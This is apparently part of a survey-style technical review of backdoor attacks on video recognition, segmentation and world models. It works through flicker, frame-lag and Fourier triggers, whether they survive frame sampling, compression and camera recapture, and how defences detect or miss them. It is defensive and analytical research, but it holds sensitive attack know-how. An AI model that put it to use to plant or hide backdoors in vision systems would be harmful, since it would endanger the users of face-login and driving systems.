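| Trigger | Poisoned videos found | Clean videos wrongly discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Frame lag | 0.00% | 13.08% |
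| Motion blur | 0.00% | 12.82% |
| Sine pattern | 34.21% | 15.17% |
| Patch | 33.77% | 14.25% |
| FTrojan | 34.12% | 13.00% |

The method found a third of the videos with image triggers and none with the two natural-looking faults, blur and frame lag. Blur is visible in individual frames, so the method cannot have missed it because the trigger was purely temporal. The image triggers change all 32 frames, while blur changes five and frame lag two or three, so the faults may leave weaker traces in the activations. Repeating the test with the patch in only three frames would test whether the number of altered frames explains the misses.

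STRIP gave similar results. When clips with frame lag or blur were blended with other clips, the uncertainty of the predictions resembled that for clean clips, while the patch and FTrojan stood out. (Li and colleagues found that FTrojan mostly escaped STRIP, so the result for this trigger depends on the network or the settings.) Blending may itself destroy the frame-lag trigger. The copied frames are identical until the defender adds a second, moving clip, which makes neighbouring frames differ again. The prediction would then vary as it does for a clean clip, and the defender would wrongly conclude that the trigger is absent.

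Pruning failed against all the triggers on Kinetics-Sounds, including the repeated ones. Clean accuracy dropped to chance while the attack success rate stayed very high. Together with the results on SlowFast, this suggests that pruning is generally a weak defense for video networks.

### Checks that compare frames

A defender who compares frames can find several of these triggers with simple arithmetic. The blue flicker of Guo, Tondi and Barni is a good example because it is so hard to see in a single frame. At their training strength of 0.07 and a cycle of two frames, the factor on the blue channel alternates between 1 and 0.86. If a face recording has an average blue value of 120, the frame averages $b_j$ run

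$$120,\ 103.2,\ 120,\ 103.2,\ \dots$$

They swing by 8.4 levels to either side of 111.6. To measure the alternation over 50 frames, the defender adds the odd frames, subtracts the even ones and divides by 50:

$$A = \left|\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}(-1)^{j+1}\, b_j\right| = 8.4$$

$A$ is the value of the spectrum of frame averages at its highest frequency, where ordinary changes contribute little. If the room gradually brightens by 10 levels over the clip, $A$ is only 0.1. Random fluctuations of 1 level in each frame average contribute about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, and noise in individual pixels almost vanishes because each frame average covers 50,176 pixels. The flicker contributes about 60 times as much as the random fluctuations.

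The red and green channels provide a further check, since a lamp or automatic exposure usually changes all three channels, while the trigger changes only blue. An attacker could weaken the flicker. To bring $A$ down to five times the random fluctuation, the strength would have to fall to about 0.006, which lowers blue by at most 1.4 levels. Nobody has tested whether a network can still learn a trigger that weak, particularly with correct labels. Guo, Tondi and Barni did not test any defence. The figures here come from assumed noise levels, not real recordings.

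The same check works less well for the 2019 brightness flicker at 1 cycle per second. A one-second clip contains only one cycle, which a moving head or an adjusting camera could also produce, so the defender would need longer recordings. The check almost always fails for the Fourier trigger, because its waves vary across the picture and cancel in the frame average unless the attacker's randomly chosen frequencies include a uniform one.

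Subtracting neighbouring frames exposes the exact copies left by frame lag, as well as the harmless copies in some converted videos. A defender can look for swapped frames by checking whether each frame resembles the next one more than the one after that, as it does in smooth motion. If the frames run 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, frame 1 is followed by frame 4, which is three steps away in the original order, and then by frame 3, which is only two steps away. A recording in its normal order rarely shows this pattern, although a still scene would hide the swap.

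A defender who has only the finished model can test it for common timing faults. In a hypothetical test, the defender takes 100 clean clips from many classes, copies each one at every delay from one to eight frames, and runs the 800 copies through the model. A clean model would sort them into many classes. The I3D model that Hammoud and colleagues poisoned with a two-frame lag would assign nearly all the clips delayed by two frames to class 0. This test takes far less computing than a search over 4.8 million values, but it finds only the faults that the defender thinks to try.

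### Defences built for data with a time axis

Riaño and colleagues took a similar approach in 2026 with event-camera recordings. Their triggers preserve the event totals, so any method that first adds up the time steps receives the same input with or without the trigger. They also tested defences that cluster or rank activations, which detected the poisoning only in some settings.

They then built a detector that does not use the model. It divides the number of events in each of the 16 time steps by the total and compares the resulting profile with those of clean training recordings. Three measures show how concentrated the events are, a fourth measures the distance from the average clean profile, and a fifth estimates whether the profile has moved along the time axis. The threshold for each measure is the value that 1 percent of 2,000 clean recordings exceed. When events are spread evenly,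 each step holds about 6 percent of them, while the Concentrate trigger puts all of them into one step.

Riaño and colleagues report that this detector finds the triggers they evaluated, and they describe their attack as hidden only from methods that collapse time. Concentrate leaves 15 of the 16 frames empty, so a frame-by-frame check would work against it too. If the five measures were independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 5 percent of clean recordings. The measure for Shift also depends on clean recordings sharing a common rhythm, which recordings of real gestures may lack.

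The detector would probably have more trouble with some of Miah and colleagues' triggers, which are designed to keep the distribution of pulses in the network close to that of clean recordings. Their slowest Rate trigger shows one frame ten times, so its event profile is perfectly even and the three measures of concentration would show nothing unusual. Comparing neighbouring frames would reveal the repetition immediately.

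For inversion, Riaño and colleagues also searched for one weight per time step, 16 numbers in all. They call this a diagnostic because weighting the steps changes the event counts, which their triggers leave unchanged. It still shows that a defender can search the time axis with little computation, without also searching every pixel.

Defences for ordinary video are further behind. *VideoPure* (2025) describes its purification method as the first of its kind for video recognition. The method partly turns a clip into noise, then reconstructs it with a video-generating model to remove small malicious changes. It needs no training and no knowledge of the protected network. The paper tests it against adversarial attacks but not backdoors. The method might remove a faint Fourier pattern, but it seems less likely to undo a delay or a swap because it aims to preserve the structure of the original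 video.

*BadVideo* also considers a defender who gives several frames at once to a general model for images and text, such as GPT-4o, and explicitly warns it that harmful content may unfold over time. Models built for moderation were ineffective in this role because their lists of hazards do not include content that changes over time. Processing every frame of a long video also takes a lot of computation.

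The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that video tasks need defences that take time into account. It recommends combining data cleaning, safer training, inspection of the finished model and checks during use, then testing the combination against attackers who know about it. No published defence for ordinary video seems to have been tested against an attacker who knows about it and uses a temporal trigger.

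### Whether people notice

There is even less evidence that people miss these triggers. Hammoud and colleagues state that their natural-looking faults appear "completely natural to human inspection" but do not test this. The only viewing test in this literature, by Xie and colleagues, used a texture within the frames, so its result does not apply to flicker or timing.

A useful test would show people clips as moving video, half of them with the trigger, and ask whether each clip contains it. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time, and with 400 judgements the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. One group should be told nothing about the trigger and another should see examples first, because a company that suspects poisoning would brief its reviewers.

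A test of frame lag would have to ask viewers whether they would remove the video from a training set, because most can probably see a video freeze for two or three frames, especially during fast movement.

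## Whether the trigger survives frame sampling, compression and filming

A trigger that escapes inspection still fails if it doesn't reach the model. Before the video gets there, a program selects frames from it, a codec usually compresses the file, and in some attacks a camera films the video playing on a screen.

### What the stride does to a flicker

A flicker with a period of $T$ frames completes $1/T$ of a cycle from one frame to the next. If the software keeps only every $s$-th frame, the flicker completes $s/T$ cycles between kept frames. Whole cycles don't show, because they return the flicker to where it started, so it appears to have a period of $1/d$ kept frames, where $d$ is the distance from $s/T$ to the nearest whole number. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wagon wheels in films seem to turn slowly or backwards.

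With a period of 2 and a stride of 2, $s/T$ is exactly 1, so $d$ is 0 and the flicker disappears. With a period of 2.8, a value that Guo, Tondi and Barni mention when they illustrate their blue flicker, $s/T$ is 0.714. The nearest whole number is 0.286 away, and the flicker reappears with a period of $1/0.286 = 3.5$ kept frames. At the training strength of 0.07, the factors on the blue channel are:

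| Frame kept | Period 2 | Period 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the software started at frame 2 instead, the middle column would be 0.86 throughout, so the clip would have a steady yellow tint and still no flicker.

Real models use very different strides, so the same flicker can be obvious to one and absent for another. The next table gives the apparent period in kept frames:

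| Stride | Example | Period 2 | Period 2.8 | Period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I3D | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 | SlowFast, fast pathway | No flicker | 3.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Recurrent or other model that takes every fifth frame | 2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 16 | SlowFast, slow pathway | No flicker | 3.5 | No flicker |
| 32 | TimeSformer | No flicker | 2.3 | No flicker |

The flicker in the 2022 experiments, which repeats every two frames, would not reach TimeSformer or either pathway of SlowFast. The experiments avoided this problem because both detectors took 50 consecutive frames as input.

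The attack can still work when sampling changes the flicker's period. If the victim uses the same stride during and after training, the same 3.5-frame period appears both times and the network can learn it. The attack is harder when a program spreads a fixed number of frames evenly over the whole video, because the stride then depends on the video's length. Suppose the flicker has a period of 8 frames and the program always takes 32 frames. A 160-frame video gives a stride of 5 and an apparent period of 2.7, a 256-frame video shows no flicker, and a 320-frame video gives an apparent period of 4. The poisoned clips then have no common period, although a network might still learn to associate any unusual flicker with the target class.

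Whether the 2019 brightness flicker survives frame sampling can depend on the starting frame. The detector kept every second frame, and the fastest flicker it could register was 6 Hz. At that frequency, the wave moves a quarter of a cycle per original frame, so odd frames catch its peaks and troughs, while even frames always catch the midpoint between them and contain no flicker. Bhalerao and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 100 percent up to this limit, presumably because their clips began on a favourable frame. An attacker at a login camera cannot choose the frame at which the software starts.

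Frame lag has a similar weakness. If a whole video runs two frames late, the only copied frames are at the beginning. A clip from the middle is then identical to an ordinary clip that starts two frames earlier, so the trigger is gone. If the picture instead freezes briefly and catches up, sampling every fifth frame usually skips the copies.

### Three tests of sampling and cropping

Hammoud and colleagues asked how many frames of a 32-frame clip the attacker should alter, given that the victim's software may discard some of them. They trained separate models with 1, 8, 16, 32 or a random number of altered frames, then tested each model with 1, 8, 16 and 32. The model trained with one altered frame did best across the test conditions. They explain that training this way imitates the worst case, in which sampling leaves only one altered frame.

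The most robust backdoor in this comparison depended least on changes over time, because the network had learned to respond to one frame. A flicker or a change in frame order cannot be reduced to one frame. Relying on a single frame does not suit every image trigger either, because the faint FTrojan pattern hardly ever worked when only one frame carried it.

Hammoud and colleagues also point out that their attacker, a contractor who trained the model, can submit a clip that already has the right length and picture size, so the software does not need to sample or crop it. This does not work if the system accepts only longer videos.

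Li and colleagues added their Fourier trigger to 32 frames and then reduced the clips to 16, to imitate an attacker who does not know how the victim samples frames. With S3D on UCF-101, the ASR was 96.36 percent, compared with 96.9 percent without the reduction, and clean accuracy was 90.98 percent.

The trigger's pulse shape makes this result unsurprising. Whichever half of the frames the software keeps, it keeps half of the trigger's energy, so the average strength per frame stays the same. The kept frames also include either frame 1, where the trigger is strongest, or frames 2 and 32, where it is nearly as strong.

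Taking a short clip from a long video would be a harder test. Suppose a video of 175 frames, seven seconds at 25 frames per second, carries the same ten waves over its whole length. About 90 percent of the trigger's energy then lies in the first 14 frames and the last 13. If a model takes 64 consecutive frames at random, only 27 of the 112 possible clips include any of those frames, so roughly three clips in four would contain almost none of the trigger. Li and colleagues' test, which they describe as realistic, started from 32 frames that were already a reduced version of the video.

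The third test applied random sampling, cropping and rotation, which cut the ASR of the corner patch from Zhao and colleagues to 56.3 percent. It bears more on cropping than on frame sampling. Cropping makes a corner a bad place for a trigger. By a rough calculation, a random 224 by 224 pixel crop of a 256 by 256 frame misses a 20 by 20 pixel corner patch entirely in 63 percent of cases and includes the whole patch in about one case in a thousand.

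The test does not separate the effects of the three operations. Sampling was probably the least harmful, since every frame contains a patch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker can make up for augmentation by poisoning more videos, but that would work only up to a point, because their attack success rate collapsed once they altered more than 70 percent of the videos in the target class.

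Cropping can remove a patch but leaves a uniform flicker intact, while changing the sampling stride can erase the flicker but barely affects the patch. None of the three tests included a flicker sampled at a changed stride.

### Compression and changing frame rates

An outsider who supplies training videos normally has to deliver them compressed. Most codecs predict each frame from its neighbours and store only the difference. They split this difference into small blocks, turn each block into coefficients for coarse and fine patterns, and round every coefficient to a multiple of some step size. A coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero.

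Rounding affects uniform and textured triggers very differently. Suppose, hypothetically, that a codec uses blocks of 8 by 8 values and a step of 16. At a strength of 0.07, the blue flicker lowers a blue value of 120 by about 17 levels. Codecs store brightness and two colour differences instead of red, green and blue, and the drop changes one of the colour differences by about 8.4 levels. The change is the same across the block, so it all goes into one coefficient of $8 \times 8.4 \approx 67$, or about four steps, and survives the rounding. Codecs often store colour at reduced resolution, but that does not weaken a uniform change.

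The Fourier trigger changes pixels by about 1.7 levels on average, in a fine texture that spreads over all 64 coefficients of a block. Each coefficient changes by about 1.7, far below 8, half the quantization step. Even the first frame's change of 5.5 levels is too small. The codec would therefore remove the trigger in flat parts of the picture. Busy parts already have large coefficients, and a small addition sometimes moves one of them to the next multiple of the step, so a little of the pattern survives.

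These estimates assume a step size. Li and colleagues measured the effect of dropping frames but reported no result for compression. Hammoud and colleagues used a compression glitch as the trigger itself, which is not evidence about whether other triggers survive compression. One could test this by saving the poisoned clips at several quality settings before training and comparing the ASR.

Compression does little damage to triggers made of timing, since a codec preserves the order of frames and stores a repeated frame in almost no space. Frame-rate conversion is more likely to damage them. Some programs delete repeated frames to save space and record a longer display time for the previous frame. A model that reads frames by count and ignores display times then never receives the repeated frames that make up a frame-lag trigger.

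Conversion also disturbs a fast flicker. Software that turns 25 frames per second into 30 by repeating every fifth frame changes a period-2 flicker of high (H) and low (L) frames as follows:

| | Frames |
|---|---|
| Before | H L H L H L H L H L |
| After | H L H L H H L H L H L L |

After the first repeated frame, high frames fall where low ones would have been. If a defender adds the odd frames and subtracts the even ones, the first and second halves of these 12 frames cancel exactly. A network with short filters might still respond to the trigger, because five out of six neighbouring pairs still alternate. The conversion could therefore make a simple flicker check miss the trigger while the backdoor still works.

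Some phones lower their frame rate in dim light. A video player can correct for this using time stamps, but a program that only counts frames cannot. When the frame rate changes, a flicker with a fixed period in frames has a varying period in seconds, and vice versa.

### What the 2019 study tested

An attacker can upload a video to a website without any filming. Face login is harder to attack because the system's camera has to film the triggered video as it plays on a screen. This recapture, which converts digital pixels to light and back again, is the main difficulty for the trigger, according to the abstract of the 2019 brightness study.

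Bhalerao and colleagues simulated recapture in software for this test instead of filming anything, as their conference slides state. The replays in the Replay-Attack collection are real recordings of screens, but the team added the flicker to the finished recordings, so the flicker itself was never shown on a screen or filmed.

Besides the rotations, scale changes and shears, the simulation included gamma correction and white balance. Gamma correction raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power $\gamma$, much as screens and cameras do. The ASR fell only marginally, and the formula of the trigger explains why. If $a_j$ is the brightness factor of frame $j$, then

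$$(a_j x_j)^\gamma = a_j^\gamma\, x_j^\gamma$$

so the flicker remains a uniform factor and only its strength changes. At a strength of 0.05 the lowest factor is 0.9, which becomes 0.73 for $\gamma = 3$ and 0.97 for $\gamma = 1/3$. Neither value removes the flicker, though a very small $\gamma$ would almost flatten it.

Bhalerao and colleagues applied white balance to each frame separately, which slightly raised the attack success rate (ASR). They think this happened because the correction stretches the flicker along with the picture's contrast.

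The simulation leaves out exposure time, automatic exposure, sensor noise, the screen's refresh and any mismatch between the frame rates of screen and camera. The study relies on two video watermarking papers, from 2001 and 2002, for its claim that brightness changes survive real recapture. Those papers concern hidden marks in films and do not cover neural networks. The study also cites them for slow changes, whereas its own attack worked best at 4 Hz and above, so the frequencies with the best support for physical survival are not the ones with the highest attack success rate.

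Guo, Tondi and Barni wrote in 2022 that the 2019 trigger's brightness changes had been shown to survive conversion to light and back. The evidence in the 2019 study does not fully support this claim.

### What a real camera does to the signal

A camera collects light for a certain exposure time $E$ and so averages over any change within it. For a smooth flicker at frequency $f$, the recorded strength shrinks by the factor

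$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f E)}{\pi f E}\right|$$

A 1/50-second exposure keeps 90 percent of a 12.5 Hz flicker, and a 1/25-second exposure keeps 64 percent. At 1 Hz the loss is negligible.

A screen that plays video at 25 frames per second shows each frame for 40 milliseconds. If the camera's exposure spans the change between two frames, it records a mixture of both. When the mixture is even, every recorded picture contains the same amount of blue, so a blue flicker that repeats every two frames disappears. The screen's and camera's clocks are never perfectly matched, so the recorded flicker would probably grow and fade over time.

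The camera may also record at a different frame rate. A blue flicker at 12.5 Hz, filmed at 30 frames per second, has a period of 2.4 recorded frames instead of the 2 that the detector learned. The tests by Guo, Tondi and Barni vary only the trigger's strength, so it is unknown how far the period can shift before the trigger stops working.

Automatic exposure weakens slow flicker. When the scene gets darker, the camera gradually brightens the picture to keep the average brightness steady. This partly cancels a dip that lasts half a second, but a much faster flicker passes before the camera can respond. A brightness trigger must therefore be slow enough not to be averaged out during a single frame's exposure, but fast enough that automatic exposure doesn't cancel it.

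White balance can erase the blue flicker in the same way. A simple form of white balance scales the red and blue channels of a frame until their averages match that of green. If it does this for each frame separately, it divides out the trigger's factor on blue. Video cameras usually adjust more slowly. Even so, the slight gain from white balance in the 2019 simulation does not carry over to a trigger made of colour.

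Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records each frame row by row. If the screen or a lamp changes while a frame is being recorded, the upper rows show the old state and the lower rows the new one. A trigger that was uniform in the file then has a horizontal boundary, possibly across the face. This undermines the argument that cropping and rotation cannot affect the trigger. A per-frame check could also detect it, because the difference in brightness is visible in a single frame.

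The Fourier trigger is the least likely to survive filming. It typically changes pixels by about 2 grey levels, no more than the sensor noise of an ordinary indoor recording, though a network can average noise over many pixels. Geometry is a greater obstacle. If the screen fills only half the width and height of the camera's picture, waves shorter than 4 pixels in the original become shorter than 2 pixels in the recording, too fine for the pixel grid. Since the attack picks its frequencies at random in both directions, about three quarters of its waves would be lost or distorted. The rest would have twice the frequency that the network learned, and a slight tilt of the screen would shift them further. The camera's clip would also have to include the few frames in which the pulse is strong.

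A brightness flicker at a strength of 0.05 affects the whole picture and darkens a pixel of value 150 by up to 15 levels. Shrinking or tilting the screen does not change that.

### When a lamp imitates the trigger

Lamps on mains electricity brighten twice per cycle, so many flicker at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid and 120 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. People do not notice this flicker, but a camera's frame rate can alias it into a slow beat. At 30 frames per second, a 100 Hz lamp goes through 3.33 cycles per frame, and the extra third of a cycle produces a beat that repeats every 3 frames, or 10 times a second.

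| Lamp | 24 frames per second | 25 frames per second | 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 4 Hz | No beat | 10 Hz |
| 120 Hz | No beat | 5 Hz | No beat |

Two of these beats lie between 4 and 6 Hz, where the 2019 trigger worked best, so an ordinary room could set off such a backdoor by accident.

A camera records a lamp's flicker only if the lamp flickers strongly and the exposure is short. If a lamp flickers at 100 Hz, an exposure of 1/100 second covers one full cycle and averages the flicker away, while an exposure of 1/200 second keeps 64 percent of it. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), a study of attacks with modulated light, reports that mains-powered lamps produce flicker patterns at short exposures, and treats them as interference that an attack has to tolerate.

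If flickering light sets off the trigger by accident, the consequences depend on the target class. In action recognition, videos from badly lit rooms would pile up under one label, and someone might investigate. In face login the target class is "alive", which is already the correct answer for a genuine user under a flickering lamp, so the accidental trigger would go unnoticed. It would matter only if someone happened to replay a video under the same lamp and the detector accepted it as live. Neither Bhalerao and colleagues nor Guo, Tondi and Barni tested clean videos under flickering light.

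Lamp flicker can also interfere with a deliberate trigger, since the camera records both. The blue trigger is less vulnerable to this because most lamps change all three colour channels together.

### Modulated light against real cameras

In *Invisible Perturbations*, light that changes too fast for people to notice leaves a pattern in rolling-shutter camera images that makes a classifier give the label the attacker wants. According to the paper, the method should suit dim or controlled indoor lighting, such as a room where the attacker has taken over an LED bulb.

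*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) models how the shutter turns modulated light into stripes and checks the model against recordings from two real cameras. An attacker can typically infer the necessary parameters from a camera's technical specifications. The stripes distort the picture much less than blinding the camera does, by common measures of image distortion. The paper also proposes adding a small component to an object detector to recognise such attacks.

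*Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) describes an attack that shines light straight into the camera lens, and gives the conditions under which the light is invisible to people but spoils the image enough to deceive a network. The beam must cover the camera's aperture, which is difficult with a moving target.

All three papers are good evidence that light can carry a hidden signal into a camera, but they attack unpoisoned models, so they don't test whether a backdoor would respond to that signal. Their patterns also lie within single frames, like the LED stripes in the 2020 attack on face recognition.

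Activating a backdoor might even be easier than fooling a clean model, because the network can learn the trigger as the camera records it. The training data would have to include poisoned videos with a filmed trigger, which no study of flicker has used.

### Physical backdoors of 2025 and 2026

No physical backdoor from 2025 or 2026 seems to use a flicker or an altered frame order as its trigger. Recent papers that call their triggers physical use visible objects. The trigger in *BadDreamer* is a delivery rider in yellow whose size and position change plausibly from frame to frame. *BadDreamer* adds the rider to the clips through manual compositing and an image-editing model, so "physical" describes what the trigger depicts, not how it got into the video.

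*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* reports an attack success rate of 91.3 to 93.7 percent with three everyday objects as triggers in clips from the existing DAVIS video collection. In a separate test with a patch, the backdoor tolerated common changes in appearance but weakened when the trigger was mostly covered or much smaller. Moving the trigger farther from the camera would also weaken the backdoor, because the trigger would look smaller.

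*FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic-sign recognition in still images, says that digital triggers are hard to use in the physical world and very sensitive to the environment. It also says that stickers and traffic cones affect every system that passes and have to be removed afterwards. Modulated light would not have to be removed, since it can be switched off from a distance. This is a reason to take light triggers seriously, even though the evidence for them is thin.

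### Ranking the triggers by physical evidence

The order below depends first on what researchers have done in front of a camera, then on how well the signal should survive according to the calculations above.

| Trigger | Best physical evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture that a person performs | Backdoor tested on real recordings with one depth camera | Accidental activation; some gestures show in a single frame |
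| Brightness flicker | Simulated recapture by Bhalerao and colleagues; watermarking research | Exposure, automatic exposure, frame-rate mismatch |
| Blue flicker | None; digital tests only | The same, plus white balance |
| Frame lag and changed frame order | None; digital tests only | A live scene cannot repeat or reorder itself, so the attacker needs a screen or the file |
| Fourier or wavelet pattern | None; one digital test of frame sampling | Changes of about 2 levels, and fine detail that filming destroys |

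Only the gesture trigger has been shown to work all the way from a performance in front of a sensor to a wrong label. Brightness flicker ranks second because its signal is large and uniform, and because attacks on clean models show that cameras pick up modulated light. The evidence for flicker is much weaker, though, because it was tested in simulation, while the gesture was tested on real recordings.

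Frame lag could in principle survive being played on a screen and filmed. But the camera would add noise to each frame, so repeated frames would no longer be identical, and a network that had learned to recognise exact copies might not respond.

Testing the brightness flicker on real equipment will require filming each replay with and without the trigger and running both recordings through a poisoned and an unpoisoned detector. Filming a screen a second time changes the traces that a rebroadcast detector uses to recognise a replay, so a higher error rate alone would not show that the trigger had activated the backdoor.

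## Video detection, segmentation and other tasks beyond labelling a clip

Nearly all of the attacks so far target a model that gives a whole clip one label. The rebroadcast detector in face login is such a model despite its name, since it sorts clips into two classes. Other video models produce an output for every frame, generate new frames or answer questions about a video, and researchers have put backdoors into several of them.

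In each frame, a video object detector draws a box around every object it finds, names the object and gives a confidence score. An attacker can therefore target the boxes as well as the labels. The trigger might make a pedestrian's box disappear, make the detector call a car a bicycle, or fill the frame with boxes around nothing. The definition of attack success rate (ASR) has to match the attacker's goal. For example, it could be the share of triggered objects that the detector misses.

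### Which detectors can respond to frame order

Many systems run an image detector on each frame separately. A trigger that only changes the order of frames reorders the lists of boxes, so it cannot add or remove a box, even if the detector was poisoned. A faint trigger spread across frames also works poorly, because the detector gets only the weak evidence in one frame at a time. Software that links the boxes into tracks may lose an object when the frames are out of order, but this would happen with any scrambled video.

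A temporal trigger can only work on a detector that combines frames. Some detectors use optical flow to align features from neighbouring frames with the current one. Others keep a memory of earlier frames, or use attention to combine an object's features with those of similar objects elsewhere in the video. The detector in *Beyond Boxes* (2024), for example, traces the outline of each object to collect its features without the background, then combines them across frames. On ImageNet VID, a standard video-detection data set, it scores 87.9 percent in mean average precision, which rewards finding the objects and penalises false boxes.

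Combining frames is still not enough for an order-only trigger. A basic attention layer replaces the features $h_t$ of an object with a weighted average

$$\tilde h_t = \sum_{s} w(h_t, h_s)\, h_s$$

where the weight $w$ depends on how well the features match. The sum is the same in any order. Unless the designer adds a code for time, such a detector can draw on 30 frames and still not register that someone shuffled them. Optical flow does depend on order, since swapping two frames reverses the estimated movement between them.

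### Attacks described as video attacks

*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (December 2025) cites two backdoors on "video object detection", but both are attacks on ordinary object detectors.

The first, *AnywhereDoor* (2025), lets the attacker choose among outcomes, such as making objects disappear or changing their labels, with a trigger that can be placed anywhere in the picture. It reports a high ASR and little loss of clean performance. The second, *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), has one version that makes the detector produce large numbers of false boxes and another that makes it miss real objects. *DETOUR* (2026), a later attack on object detection, also lists both as object-detection attacks and does not mention video.

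Neither attack has a trigger that depends on time. In a video, the same patch or object would appear in every frame, making it a repeated trigger, so we can't infer anything about temporal triggers from the attacks' success rates on pictures.

Triggers that people can wear are also visible in a single frame. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used a T-shirt from a market as the trigger, and the detector stopped drawing a box around anyone who wore it. This is a more realistic physical attack than any flicker trigger so far. No published backdoor on a video object detector seems to use a temporal trigger.

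### Segmentation: image triggers that fail at first

A segmentation model marks which pixels belong to an object. SAM2, the main model in the December 2025 paper, follows an object through a video after a user points it out with a click, a box or a complete outline, called a mask. It processes the frames in order and keeps a memory bank of what the object looked like earlier.

The attacker in this paper fine-tunes a public model on poisoned data and publishes the result for others to download. The attack aims to make the object disappear, so the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of frames for which the model returns an empty mask. Ordinary poisoning, which pairs triggered training frames with empty masks, hardly works with 5 percent of the training data poisoned. The table gives the ASR in percent on the DAVIS collection, first for ordinary poisoning and then for the paper's own method.

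| Trigger | Click | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch in a corner | 3.5 → 93.0 | 0.0 → 92.2 | 0.0 → 48.3 |
| Faint square of random texture | 3.4 → 95.3 | 0.0 → 94.1 | 0.0 → 66.1 |
| Slight warping | 3.5 → 85.5 | 0.0 → 87.0 | 0.0 → 43.6 |
| Low frequencies from another picture | 4.0 → 64.9 | 0.0 → 52.2 | 0.0 → 26.3 |

Even the 3 to 4 percent for clicks is mostly not caused by the backdoor, because an unpoisoned model also returns an empty mask for 2.1 percent of the same frames.

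The paper traces the failure to the image encoder, the part of SAM2 that turns a frame into features. During ordinary poisoning, triggered and clean frames push the encoder's weights in similar directions, so it never learns to tell them apart. The user's prompt also keeps pointing the model at the real object. The new method therefore trains in two stages. In the first, it changes only the encoder $f$ and minimises

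$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{trig}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{trig}}}\lVert f(x) - f'(x_{\text{target}})\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{clean}}}\lVert f(x) - f'(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $f'$ is the encoder of a clean model and $x_{\text{target}}$ is a picture the attacker picks. The first term gives every triggered frame the features of that picture, and the second keeps the features of clean frames unchanged. In the second stage, the attacker trains only the part of the model that draws the masks, so that it returns an empty mask for the target picture's features whatever the prompt.

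Nearly all of the attack's effect comes from the first stage, which alone reaches an attack success rate of 94.4 percent for clicks, compared with 3.9 percent for the second stage alone.

Each $x$ in the formula is a single frame, and the attack does not change the memory bank, which links frames. The trigger is also repeated in every frame of the triggered test videos, so the high ASR is no evidence that SAM2 could learn a trigger spread across frames.

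The experiments don't test whether a brief trigger could do lasting damage through the model's memory. If the trigger appears only in the first second of a video and the model loses the object there, the memory then holds frames in which the object was missing, and the model might fail to find it again after the trigger has gone. Testing this would require only videos with the trigger in the first few frames. An order-only trigger might also work on a model of this kind, though some versions use less information about frame order. For example, MedSAM2, a medical variant, selects what to remember by confidence and dissimilarity, regardless of when the frames occurred.

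The backdoor harms clean performance more than the paper suggests when it describes that performance as largely preserved, mainly by comparison with the other attacks. With the patch and clicks, the combined score for region and outline falls from 0.526 for the unpoisoned model to 0.377 for the backdoored one. The paper's formula for that score implies that outline accuracy alone drops from about 0.41 to 0.20. A user who compared the downloaded model with the original could notice the drop.

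However, the unpoisoned model may be a poor baseline because it was probably undertrained. In the paper's attempt to remove the backdoor, ten more epochs of training on a tenth of the clean data raised the overlap between predicted and true masks to 0.784, well above the unpoisoned model's 0.642. The extra training did not remove the backdoor, which still had an attack success rate of 97.8 percent.

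In the robustness tests, heavy JPEG compression raised the ASR for mask prompts from 42.7 to 76.1 percent. Compression is unlikely to make a patch clearer, so some of these empty masks may come from the damaged picture rather than the trigger. Compressing clean videos in the same way would have shown whether this happened.

### World models: a rider who disappears

A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene. *BadDreamer* attacks VaViM, a world model that predicts the next frames from a car's front camera. A second model uses these predictions to plan the car's path.

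Each training window has eight frames, four as the model's input and four for it to predict. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four and leaves the last four unchanged. The model learns to predict an empty road ahead when this rider appears. Every frame of a poisoned window is a plausible street scene, so checking frames one at a time would reveal little wrong, but anyone who played the window would see the rider vanish between the fourth and fifth frames.

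The attack counts as a success if the rider is missing from all four predicted frames. With 5 percent of the training windows poisoned, this happened in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 18.8 percent for an unpoisoned model. The planning model, trained only on correct driving data, then continued forward in 90.3 percent of the cases where it should have slowed or stopped, compared with 17.5 percent when it used the unpoisoned world model. The experiment measured planned paths, not collisions.

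The rider grows and moves as it approaches, but it is visible in each of the four frames, so by the definitions used here it is closer to a repeated trigger than a temporal one. The rider's appearance matters, since a rider in blue set off the same behaviour only 34.2 percent of the time and a yellow bicycle only 39.9 percent.

*BadDreamer* nevertheless describes the backdoor as spatio-temporal, because it works better when the rider is in view throughout. The evidence is a comparison between windows with the rider in all four observed frames and a "Loose" set that also allows partial exposure:

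| Model | Rider in all four frames | Loose set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 18.8% | 11.3% | 7.5 points |
| 2.5% of windows poisoned | 86.2% | 77.6% | 8.6 points |
| 5% of windows poisoned | 92.5% | 78.4% | 14.1 points |

The unpoisoned model also has a gap, so about half of the 14 points may be unrelated to the backdoor. At the lower poisoning rate, the gap is almost the same as without poisoning. Subtracting percentages this close to 100 is crude, but the result makes a strong effect of duration unlikely.

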